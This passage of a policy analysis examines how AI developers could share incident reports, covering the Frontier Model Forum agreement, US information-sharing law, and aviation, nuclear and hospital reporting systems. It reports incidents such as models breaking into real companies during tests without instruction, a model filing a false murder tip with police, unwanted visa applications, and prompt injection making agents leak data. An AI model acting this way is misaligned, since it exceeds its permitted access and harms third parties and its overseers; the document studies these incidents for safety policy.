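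Protections that reduced a reporting member's loss from 15 to 11 would make universal reporting worth 3 units to each member. It would still be fragile, because the chance that the arrangement continues would have to be at least 11/14, or about 79%, compared with 36% for the victims. Developers therefore need both the extra protection and more confidence in each other than banks do.

Removing names from reports may not help much in a small group. If there are only half a dozen developers, the others could often guess who wrote a report from the tools or the test it describes. An unnamed bank is hard to pick out in FS-ISAC, which has more than 5,000 members.

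A developer that stays silent also risks having someone else reveal the incident. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by developers, government evaluators, and companies that AI agents had breached. If exposure would cause a silent developer a loss of 12 units and has a 50% chance of happening, the expected loss from silence is 6 units. Reporting at a loss of 15 units is then only 9 units worse than silence, provided that it removes the risk of exposure. This pressure to report is weakest for near-misses inside a company, which have no outside witnesses.

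Anthropic published the police case even though the police system had marked the tip as spam, so the drawbacks of disclosure do not always deter a company. But Anthropic chose what to include and may gain more than most developers from a reputation for candor, so its example does not show that a less safety-minded company would do the same.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers already have a private channel of their own. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI, the most advanced models. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricted the sharing to them and listed three categories:

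- "Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws" may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The examples include jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, which is tampering with its training data.
- "Threats" involve unauthorized access to models or manipulation of them.
- "Capabilities of concern" could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples are capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy.

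The Forum also limits what recipients may do with the information, which the Traffic Light Protocol does not. Its issue brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a developer may use a report to create synthetic training data that fixes a known safety gap, or to improve its monitoring or tests. If members obey these limits, reporting an incident should give rivals less of a competitive advantage. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how the Forum would enforce it.

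By February 2026, members had used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum drew on the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful work. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it did not say how many reports there had been or describe any failure that a report had prevented.

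The best-publicized use concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing methods of detecting unauthorized distillation by Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, an article relaying Bloomberg's reporting. All three companies were victims with a commercial interest in stopping the same adversaries, which made reciprocity easy. Their cooperation is therefore little evidence of whether they would report their own failures.

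Failures without an attacker fit the agreement only in part. A weakness that compromises a model's "intended functionality" need not involve an adversary, but every example in that category does. Model autonomy offers another way in. How the categories apply to particular events is a matter of interpretation:

| Event | Closest category | Is it covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak data | Exploitable flaw | Yes |
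| A model breaks into a real company during a test | Capability of concern | Probably, as evidence of hacking ability and autonomy |
| A model submits real visa applications | Weakness | Unclear, since the harm was small |
| A chatbot encourages a user's delusions | Weakness | Probably not, given the focus on large-scale risks |

The Forum argues in its brief that near-misses and early warning signs often belong in voluntary sharing, because a legal duty to report all of them would bury the important ones. It also acknowledges that companies share less when they fear regulatory penalties, liability or competitive harm. But the latest update on the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page is from May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The Forum's pages therefore do not show whether members used the channel for that incident or the ones Anthropic found afterward.

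### Who is left out

The Forum's six members build models, and some also run large businesses that deploy them. A hospital that gives an agent access to its records sets the agent's permissions, but it doesn't belong to the Forum. Nor do other developers, such as DeepSeek in China, whose models can fail in the same ways. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers first.

Existing ISACs could reach many deployers. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot in which state and local governments will use OpenAI's technology to find and prioritize weaknesses in their systems, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). OpenAI's role is to supply defensive tools. The participating governments will also learn how those tools fail, and MS-ISAC could collect what they learn if it chose to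 make that part of its job.

Organizations harmed by an AI system have evidence that its developer lacks, such as their own server logs. The State Department or the Philadelphia police would be unlikely to join a developers' group because of one bad form, but the group could include them for that case. Outside researchers help by asking questions that insiders have not asked. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only when it assembled records for METR. A group whose members all face similar commercial pressure might be slower to request such records from each other.

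The public has the least access to incident data, though it may have the most at stake. GovAI says voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. A private exchange between developers would not answer those questions for anyone outside it.

### The case for a small group

A developer might show five competitors an action log that it would never show 5,000 strangers. Some of the material is dangerous in itself. A collection of working jailbreaks, for example, helps anyone who wants to misuse a model. Each additional member also makes a leak more likely. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking a report, a group of six keeps it secret about 94% of the time, but a group of 100 only about 37%.

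Members of a small group can also get to know one another, which makes it easier to notice who never contributes. They can act on technical details without sorting through reports meant for other readers. The commenter on the Forum's agreement suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers may be more willing to approve sharing with other labs than publication. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. Meserole has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but trust does take time to build. The Forum spent about a year on the scope and legal protections of its agreement before anyone signed it.

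This argument is strongest for raw logs and unrepaired flaws, and much weaker for a tested fix, which deployers may need more than rival developers do. The small group also makes each report less valuable. With six members instead of eight, a report in the toy example saves the others only 10 units, so members would accept a smaller loss to keep the exchange going.

A developers' group could keep the log among its members and give deployers the test and the fix after a short delay, much as MS-ISAC releases its finished reports. Each deployer that used the fix would make the report more useful, and none could leak the log. The developer that reported the incident would still need protection from deployers, which might, for example, sue after learning that its model had failed.

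## What United States law protects when companies share

Before a developer tells other companies about a failure, its lawyers will ask who could use the report against it. A person whose data appears in the report might sue, a regulator might treat it as an admission of wrongdoing, and competitors that share information might face an antitrust case. Congress addressed these concerns for cyberattacks in the 2015 Act, the law behind the government's Automated Indicator Sharing service. The Act's protections are strong, but they cover only certain kinds of information, and most protect the sharing of a report, not the conduct it describes.

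### Threats, indicators and defensive measures

The protections depend on three definitions. The U.S. Code defines a *cybersecurity threat* as an action "on or through an information system" that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or the information in it. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and actions that only violate the terms of a consumer service or license.

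This wording does not require a criminal or a hostile state. But "effort" usually implies that someone is trying to do something, and it is unclear whether an AI agent acting without instructions can make an effort. Applying the Act to such an agent is an interpretation that a court or agency could reject.

A *cyber threat indicator* is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of eight listed items. The list is much broader than the file hashes and server addresses that security staff usually call indicators. It includes the harm an incident caused and any *security vulnerability*, meaning a feature of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help to defeat a security control. Security vulnerabilities are the most promising item for AI failures because they can exist without an attack. The word "necessary" may exclude background material useful to other developers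 but not needed to describe the problem.

A *defensive measure* is a device, procedure, technique or similar step that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. A monitor that stops an AI agent from reaching outside networks could qualify. The definition in the U.S. Code (2020) excludes measures that substantially harm other people's systems, or provide unauthorized access to them, without the owners' consent, so it does not cover breaking into an attacker's server.

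### Conditions for protection

To be protected, a company must share information for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a system or its information from a threat or a vulnerability. The definition refers to "an information system", so the system apparently need not belong to the company. A developer could share information to keep other developers' models out of other people's networks.

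The U.S. Code also requires the company to check an indicator for personal data before sharing it, either by reviewing it or by running software designed to find such data. The company must remove anything it knows to be information about a specific person, unless that information relates directly to a threat. For example, it can usually leave in an attacker's email address but must remove a bystander's.

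Removing personal information is easy with a list of server addresses and hard with an AI agent's log. The test runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems lasted up to 34 hours, and one model reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. Someone would have to find and remove any names in those rows. The duty covers only what the company knows at the time, so a company that honestly misses something need not lose the Act's protection, but one that skips the review altogether would not meet the condition.

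Recipients must also guard the information against unauthorized access and obey any lawful restrictions that the source places on its "sharing or use". This provision appears to give some legal force to a Traffic Light Protocol label attached to an indicator, although the label is not legally binding by itself. The provision could also support a ban on using the indicator to train AI models, which the label cannot express. However, it specifies no penalty and doesn't apply to reports outside the Act's definitions.

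### Lawsuits over sharing

The U.S. Code requires courts to promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure in accordance with the Act. Nonprofits count as private entities, so this also covers most ISACs. For instance, if a developer shared a qualifying report that blamed a supplier's software for a failure, the supplier could not successfully sue over the sharing.

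The liability provision does not protect a developer from claims over an incident just because the developer reported it, so a company that a model broke into could still sue over the break-in. The Act also does not require anyone to share a warning or act on one, although other laws might.

To qualify, reports to the federal government must go through a DHS process that accepts emails, web forms and automated submissions. The Act makes exceptions for follow-up discussions of an earlier report and for a regulated company's communications with its own regulator about a threat. The president may choose another agency to run an additional process, but not the Department of Defense, including the NSA.

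That exclusion could affect AI developers. The White House has put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process for them to report incidents, according to Hoefer. If developers sent their reports straight to the Pentagon, they might not be protected from lawsuits over those reports. Routing qualifying reports through DHS first could avoid this problem.

### Antitrust cases

Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating the antitrust laws, subject to limits elsewhere in the Act. They may also help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat.

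The exemption covers information and assistance, but apparently not joint business decisions. If several developers learn from a shared report that a supplier has misconfigured its test environments, each can decide to drop the supplier, but an agreement to drop it together could look like a boycott. An agreement to hold back new models until every developer had fixed a common flaw would also go beyond exchanging information, even if made for a good reason.

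The antitrust exemption is also slightly narrower than the protection from lawsuits. A company is protected from lawsuits when it shares information to guard against either a threat or a vulnerability, but the exemption applies only to information that helps deal with a threat. The difference will rarely matter for ordinary software, since people fix vulnerabilities to keep attackers out, but it could matter for a flaw that makes an AI agent exceed its limits with no attacker involved.

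### Public records, privilege and discovery

Federal agencies must withhold indicators and defensive measures that companies submit under the Act from anyone who requests them under freedom of information law. A similar rule covers state and local governments. The exemption covers only indicators and defensive measures, so a journalist might be able to get other material in an incident report.

Under the Act, submitting an indicator to the federal government does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection, but there is no equivalent rule for information that a company gives to a competitor or an ISAC. Companies often have lawyers direct incident investigations, partly so that privilege will keep the findings confidential. A developer that sends its lawyers' analysis to competitors may lose that privilege.

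A related risk is discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other. Unlike the law on some medical safety reports, the Act does not protect shared reports from discovery. Someone suing over a break-in could demand the report from the developer, and perhaps from every company that received a copy. A cautious developer might therefore describe what its model did but leave out why it thinks the model did it, which is often what other developers most need to know.

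### Regulators and prosecutors

Government agencies at any level may not use an indicator that a company submitted under the Act to regulate the company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement actions. However, regulators with specific authority over cybersecurity may use the indicator to inform new rules.

The word "lawful" could exclude the cases that developers worry about most. If a model's break-in at another company violated the law, the developer probably could not rely on this provision. An agency could presumably also act on evidence it obtained elsewhere, such as from that company.

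The government may also use submitted information to prosecute certain crimes, including unauthorized access to computers under section 1030 of the federal criminal code, the main US law against hacking. That law mostly punishes knowing or intentional acts, so a case against a developer that never directed the break-in seems unlikely. But the developer's lawyers would have to consider that its report could become evidence.

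### Three AI incidents under the Act

The table applies the Act's list of indicators to three events. In the first, hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak data. In the second, during a test, a model enters an outside company's system without being told to. The third is the false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police.

| The Act covers information on | Prompt injection | Uninstructed break-in | False police tip |
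|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Malicious reconnaissance | Only if the attacker probed the target | Yes, if the model searched for weaknesses | No |
| (B) A method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability | Yes, the hidden text | Yes, the model's way in | No, the form was open to anyone |
| (C) A security vulnerability | Yes, the agent's tendency to obey such text | Yes for the company's weakness, probably for the gap in the test network | Doubtful |
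| (D) A way to make a legitimate user unwittingly help defeat a control | Probably | No | No |
| (E) Malicious command and control | Arguably | Yes | No |
| (F) The harm an incident caused | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| (G) Any other attribute of a threat | Yes | Probably | Only if the tip was a threat |
| (H) Any combination of these | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

The prompt injection is the easy case because an attacker acts through a computer system to obtain data without permission, which is what Congress had in mind. The only real difficulty is that Congress wrote some items assuming the user would be a person. In (D), for example, the "user" who unwittingly helps the attacker might be the agent or the person who told it to read the page. The ambiguity hardly matters, because the hidden text already qualifies under (B).

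The break-in also seems to meet the definition of a threat. The model acted through a computer system and got into data without the data owner's authorization. Its testers had told it to attack a fictional target, but they could not authorize an attack on a real company. A court that read "effort" as requiring a human purpose might disagree, although the model was pursuing a goal.

The Act's definitions of malicious reconnaissance and malicious command and control do not require malice, so the word "malicious" is less of an obstacle than it looks. Malicious reconnaissance is probing or monitoring a system to find its vulnerabilities, by a method associated with a known or suspected threat. Malicious command and control is a method for remotely accessing or using a system without authorization. The research model that scanned about 9,000 targets during one of Anthropic's tests would fit the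 definition of reconnaissance if its break-in counts as a threat.

Some parts of a report on the break-in would be better protected than others. The weakness that let the model in is a vulnerability, and a monitor that blocks such behavior is a defensive measure. The model's version, tools and instructions could be "attributes" of the threat under (G). An analysis of how the model's training made it reckless is harder to fit under the law, because it may not be necessary to describe or identify the threat. A test that reproduces the failure might count as a procedure that detects a vulnerability.

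The police tip probably falls outside the Act. The model filled out a public form that accepted messages from anyone, so it didn't defeat a security control or gain access to anything. The police computers handled the tip as intended, and the falsehood could mislead only the people who read it. This weakens the best argument for coverage, which is that a false tip damages the "integrity" of police information. The case for coverage would be much stronger if a model sent so many tips that the form stopped working, because that would affect the system's availability.

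The model's instructions didn't ban submitting forms, and that gap could also count as a vulnerability, but only if the instructions were a security control. The Act defines a security control as a protection for information systems, and a rule against lying to the police protects something else. Item (F) is doubtful for a similar reason. Another part of the U.S. Code defines "cyber incident" to exclude events that do not actually jeopardize information or systems, though the Act does not adopt that definition.

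The visa case is more like the police tip than the break-ins, since the model used a public website and the State Department said its systems were never compromised, according to Hoefer. A chatbot's dangerous medical advice would fit the Act's definitions even less.

Developers may still share reports that the Act does not cover, as long as no other law or contract forbids it, but they would do so without the Act's protections. Developers therefore get the most legal protection for reporting the failures that most resemble attacks.

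Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said there was a good argument that the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI. He would still like Congress to add new ones, for example for distillation attacks. The exclusion for violations of consumer terms of service may be part of the difficulty with these attacks, since someone who collects a competitor's outputs through ordinary consumer accounts may be doing little more than breaking those terms.

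### A law that keeps expiring

Congress let the Act expire on its original end date, September 30, 2025. It reinstated the Act briefly, then let it lapse again in January 2026. Congress later revived it, and in September a funding bill moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. As of December 8, Congress had still not renewed it.

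Under the U.S. Code, the Act's provisions still apply to information that companies shared before the Act expired. Sharing during a lapse is riskier. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would retroactively protect companies for the period after the first expiry. They would not need that protection if the old provisions had continued to cover new sharing.

Members of both parties support long-term renewal. Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would extend the Act through fiscal year 2035, and in 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved its own bill with a similar end date. On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension in the annual defense bill. The House version includes one, but the Senate version does not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing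 law*).

The main obstacle to renewal is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul wants any long-term renewal to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The dispute is largely about past conduct by the agency CISA that Paul says threatened free speech. Peters says Paul is confusing the agency with the Act, which has the same initials. Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration have asked for a simple extension.

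Daniel told Roll Call that existing groups had not changed their sharing much, but that uncertainty about the law may have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. A new AI sharing center would face the same uncertainty, because its members would have to agree on rules and build systems without knowing whether the law would last more than a few months.

### Meetings without the old protections

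Companies also lost a protection for group discussions with the government. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let executives and officials talk about threats without creating antitrust or regulatory problems for the companies. DHS dismantled it in 2025 and fifteen months later set up a replacement called ANCHOR-CI, short for Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure.

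The new body restores a formal place to meet, but the DHS filing that created it omits CIPAC's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said industry leaders had relied on those protections to speak candidly about vulnerabilities. He wants the government to address the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

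The 2015 Act can fill part of this gap, since people can share an indicator in a meeting as well as by email, but it does not cover everything they might say in a frank discussion. That is a bigger problem for AI failures without an attacker, where participants may have no server address to share and mostly need to discuss how their tests, controls and management failed.

### From threats to a safe harbor

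In October 2026 the Trump administration was using threats to try to make AI developers report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning from the White House's new AI task force that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The administration had also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

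The task force changed its approach at a White House meeting on November 12, where its officials told federal agencies that their standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing important information. The officials recommended that agencies limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界, attributes these details to an unnamed official.

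It is unclear which incidents the task force had in mind. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting, describes a discussion of how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. These organizations would be victims of the attacks, whereas a developer whose model broke into a company would need a different kind of protection.

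In a December 7 memo, the White House told regulators to immediately review their policies on cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents and to find lawful ways to encourage voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have 12 months to do this. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and agencies are supposed to propose ways to reduce the liability that a report can create (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*).

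The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) describes the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress does not renew the 2015 Act. The memo could replace only part of the Act. The president can tell federal agencies how to use their enforcement powers, but a memo cannot make a court dismiss a private lawsuit or create a new exemption from public records law. It might, however, limit a regulator's response to the incident itself, which the Act does not cover.

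Suppose a developer reports that its model broke into another company. On a plain reading, the two would affect its legal risks as follows:

| Risk to the developer | The 2015 Act, while in force | The December memo |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit over sharing the report | Protected if it met the conditions | No protection |
| Lawsuit by the company the model entered | No protection | No protection |
| Antitrust case over an exchange with competitors | Exempt if the exchange helps to deal with a threat | At most, restraint by federal agencies |
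| Public records request | Exempt for indicators and defensive measures | No new exemption |
| Demand for the report in a lawsuit | No protection | No protection |
| Federal penalty for the break-in | Limits on using the report, but only for lawful activities | Possible relief, depending on the agency |

The memo provides no relief until an agency acts on it, and agencies may offer different terms. A developer would want those terms in writing before reporting anything serious. The memo is also about cybersecurity, so an agency could reasonably conclude it does not apply to a false police tip or a chatbot's harmful advice.

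### Could a shield hide negligence?

A developer might connect a dangerous test to the internet because nobody checked the network. If the developer could avoid any penalty by reporting the incident, it would have less reason to be careful next time. The public might also never learn of the mistake, because an agency could have to withhold parts of the report.

According to Stan, the administration answers that companies remain responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities they report and for strengthening their defenses. This should make the same failure less likely to recur, but it does not help the people already harmed. A better reply is that the memo concerns incidents that companies could legally keep to themselves, and a regulator that never hears of an incident cannot punish anyone for it or warn others.

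The 2015 Act still lets victims sue, but they can do so only if they know what happened. Neither of the first two organizations that Anthropic reached about its models' break-ins had noticed them. An agency could therefore limit relief to companies that promptly tell the victims, and refuse it to companies that knew about a flaw and ignored it.

Agencies also don't have to waive the whole penalty to make reporting worthwhile. In an invented example, the fine for a negligent incident is 10 units, and a regulator has a 20% chance of discovering one that the company conceals. Concealing the incident then costs the company 2 units on average, while reporting it costs 10.

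| Policy | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting | What the company would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fine for everyone | 2 | 10 | Silence |
| No fine for companies that report | 2 | 0 | Reporting |
| Fine of 1 for companies that report | 2 | 1 | Reporting |
| Fine of 30 for concealment, 5 for companies that report | 6 | 5 | Reporting |

With a complete waiver, negligence costs the company nothing, down from an average of 2 units originally. Under the last policy it costs 5, so the company has more reason to be careful than it did originally, and it still does better by reporting. The October threats and the November offer would therefore work better together than alone. The figures leave out lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, which could still make silence more attractive. They also apply only if the company has noticed the incident. A developer that rarely checks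 its records would have little to report, so regulators might also need to reward companies for checking.

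## How aviation, nuclear power and medicine share failures without attackers

Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals had to learn from failures long before AI developers did, and most of those failures involved no attacker. In the United States, pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, and hospitals send analyses of medical errors to organizations that courts mostly cannot force to hand over their files. These arrangements differ in how they protect people and in how much they can do about a reported danger.

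### A near-miss that only one airline heard about

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance on the way to Dulles airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but nobody had a way to tell pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

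The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to collect such warnings, but pilots had good reason not to confess to an agency that punishes them for breaking its rules. The FAA therefore paid NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). ASRS opened in April 1976 and accepts reports from anyone, including controllers, mechanics and flight attendants.

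### What a pilot gets for reporting

Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA does not ask NASA for the reports and does not use them to punish anyone, except when they concern crimes or accidents. A report can also spare a pilot the penalty for the mistake itself. The FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a license if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
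- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they noticed it or should have noticed it.

The FAA may still record that the pilot broke a rule, and it can investigate if it learns of the event from someone else. But the waiver covers the pilot's own mistake, which is more protection than the 2015 Act offers companies.

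Counting the ten days from discovery would suit AI failures, which can take months to surface. Anthropic told the police about its model's false murder tip nine days after discovering it. That notice would have just met a similar deadline, unless a regulator decided that the company should have found the tip sooner.

### From a confession to a public record

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They forward reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. For all other reports, an analyst may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then detaches the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and address and mails it back as a receipt. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, which a pilot can later show the FAA as proof of having reported.

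The analysts combine reports about the same event, remove identifying details and enter selected cases in a database that anyone can search. They then destroy the originals. The FAA said in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever can fix it, though it cannot order them to do so. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway, so that pilots would not mistake a stretch of pavement for an active taxiway. After another, the FAA promised to correct a chart whose holding pattern differed from the one on the controllers' chart.

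ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and about 11,000 a month in 2025, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). It has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. In February 2026, 53% of reports came from airline and air taxi pilots, and about 3% each from controllers and mechanics.

NASA has not been able to pay for enough experts to read so many reports. Linda Connell, then the director of ASRS, told InvestigateWest that the program's funding had been flat since 1997 and that only about 20% of reports were fully processed, which included a call to the reporter and a place in the public database.

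### Pooled data from airlines

Many airlines run reporting programs of their own. In the Aviation Safety Action Program, a committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials reviews each employee's report and looks for ways to fix the problem. Employers cannot discipline anyone based on a report the committee has accepted. Airlines also analyze data from flight recorders, which can reveal a dangerous landing approach that no pilot reported.

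The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) pools both kinds of information. The nonprofit MITRE removes airline and pilot identities, combines the data and gives participants dashboards for comparing themselves with others. The program grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

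ASIAS is much more secretive than ASRS. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, may request information from it only about specific airline accidents. The program's board must approve every request and review anything the NTSB wants to publish.

For AI developers, ASIAS may be the closer model of the two. Pilots usually notice when they almost hit a mountain, but Anthropic's staff learned that its models had broken into other companies only when they searched old records. Pooled records could reveal near-misses that no engineer knew to report.

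### Warnings before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB found that the reporting systems had contained warnings for years.

Between February 2020 and October 2024, airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport through their employers' programs. ASRS had 33 such reports going back to 1988. In one from April 2024, a pilot described a helicopter about 300 feet below a landing jet and asked for better separation between airplanes and helicopters. Radar data from October 2021 to December 2024 showed 15,214 cases of an airliner and a helicopter coming within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Many of these were probably routine, because pilots there could legally keep their distance by sight, but in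 85 cases the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

After a near-collision in the same area in 2013, local controllers proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. It also refused to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, saying that "hotspots" were for traffic on the ground. FAA software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the encounters as a near-collision.

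Other organizations had only some of the information. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, had no access to the radar data, and the data it sent to ASIAS took three to six months to appear on the dashboards. Helicopter operators mostly did not know that their aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

The NTSB recommended a public database of close encounters and a process for promptly notifying everyone involved. An AI center could also fail to notify everyone involved if it told developers about a near-miss but not the company whose website or network the agent had almost damaged.

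### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is closed to the public, like an ISAC, but it mostly deals with broken equipment and human error. The US nuclear industry founded it in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its 22 members include every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the country. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026.

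Members send INPO operating data every month, along with accounts of events and equipment failures. INPO's staff look for trends and write event reports at four levels. Reports at the top two levels set standards that INPO expects every plant to meet, while those at the lowest level are for information only.

About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each nuclear plant. The team includes staff from other plants, who know the work and may bring ideas back to their own plants. It watches operators respond to simulated emergencies, compares the plant with the industry's standards and scores it from 1 to 5. The team presents the results to the chief executive of the company that owns the plant, and INPO later checks whether the company has fixed the problems.

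INPO has an annual budget of about $110 million, mainly from dues, and a staff of about 375. Members lend it roughly a third of its technical staff for 18 to 24 months. INPO expected members to provide another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shares general lessons with all its members but keeps each plant's evaluation confidential, so the public cannot find out how a nearby plant scored. Members agree not to use INPO's information for competitive advantage and to avoid bringing its documents into lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff would not speak frankly if outsiders could misuse what they said.

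### Why nuclear plants comply

INPO can take a complaint to a company's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and can finally suspend the company's membership. Most companies would want to avoid the embarrassment. INPO also sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, and the results affect members' insurance rates.

The regulator, the NRC, adds further pressure. If INPO finds that a plant has violated federal rules, it tells the managers so that they can report the violation themselves. If they don't, INPO must make sure the NRC learns of it, so confidentiality does not allow a plant to hide a violation from the government. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

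Companies accept this scrutiny largely because an accident at one plant can hurt them all, which gives each operator a financial interest in how well its competitors run their reactors. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan spurred Germany to phase out nuclear power and halted an expected revival in the United States.

Newer reactor companies seem less convinced. Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Several others said they might join later, and one thought a system designed for large reactors might need changes for small ones. Most of the new companies have never built a reactor, so they haven't seen how INPO's advice could save them money.

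AI developers are more like these startups than like the established utilities. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict regulation for all of them. But after a smaller failure, customers might switch to a competitor, which would have little reason to help the first company improve.

### A legal privilege for hospitals

Healthcare was among the fields that copied ASRS, according to NASA, but the main US law on sharing information about medical errors works differently. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals that work with a patient safety organization (PSO) registered with the Department of Health and Human Services get a legal privilege that keeps certain documents out of court. The PSO studies reports from several hospitals and advises them on how to prevent similar events.

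The privilege covers *patient safety work product*, which includes reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for and sends to a PSO, as well as the PSO's own analyses. With narrow exceptions, such as for some criminal cases, a person suing the hospital cannot demand these documents or use them as evidence. The patient's medical record and other original records remain available, and a hospital cannot make them secret by sending a copy to a PSO. An injured patient can therefore find out what treatment they received, but not necessarily what the hospital later concluded about its mistakes.

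A similar privilege would fill the gap the 2015 Act leaves on discovery. An AI developer could tell others why it thinks its model failed, and victims could still get the original logs.

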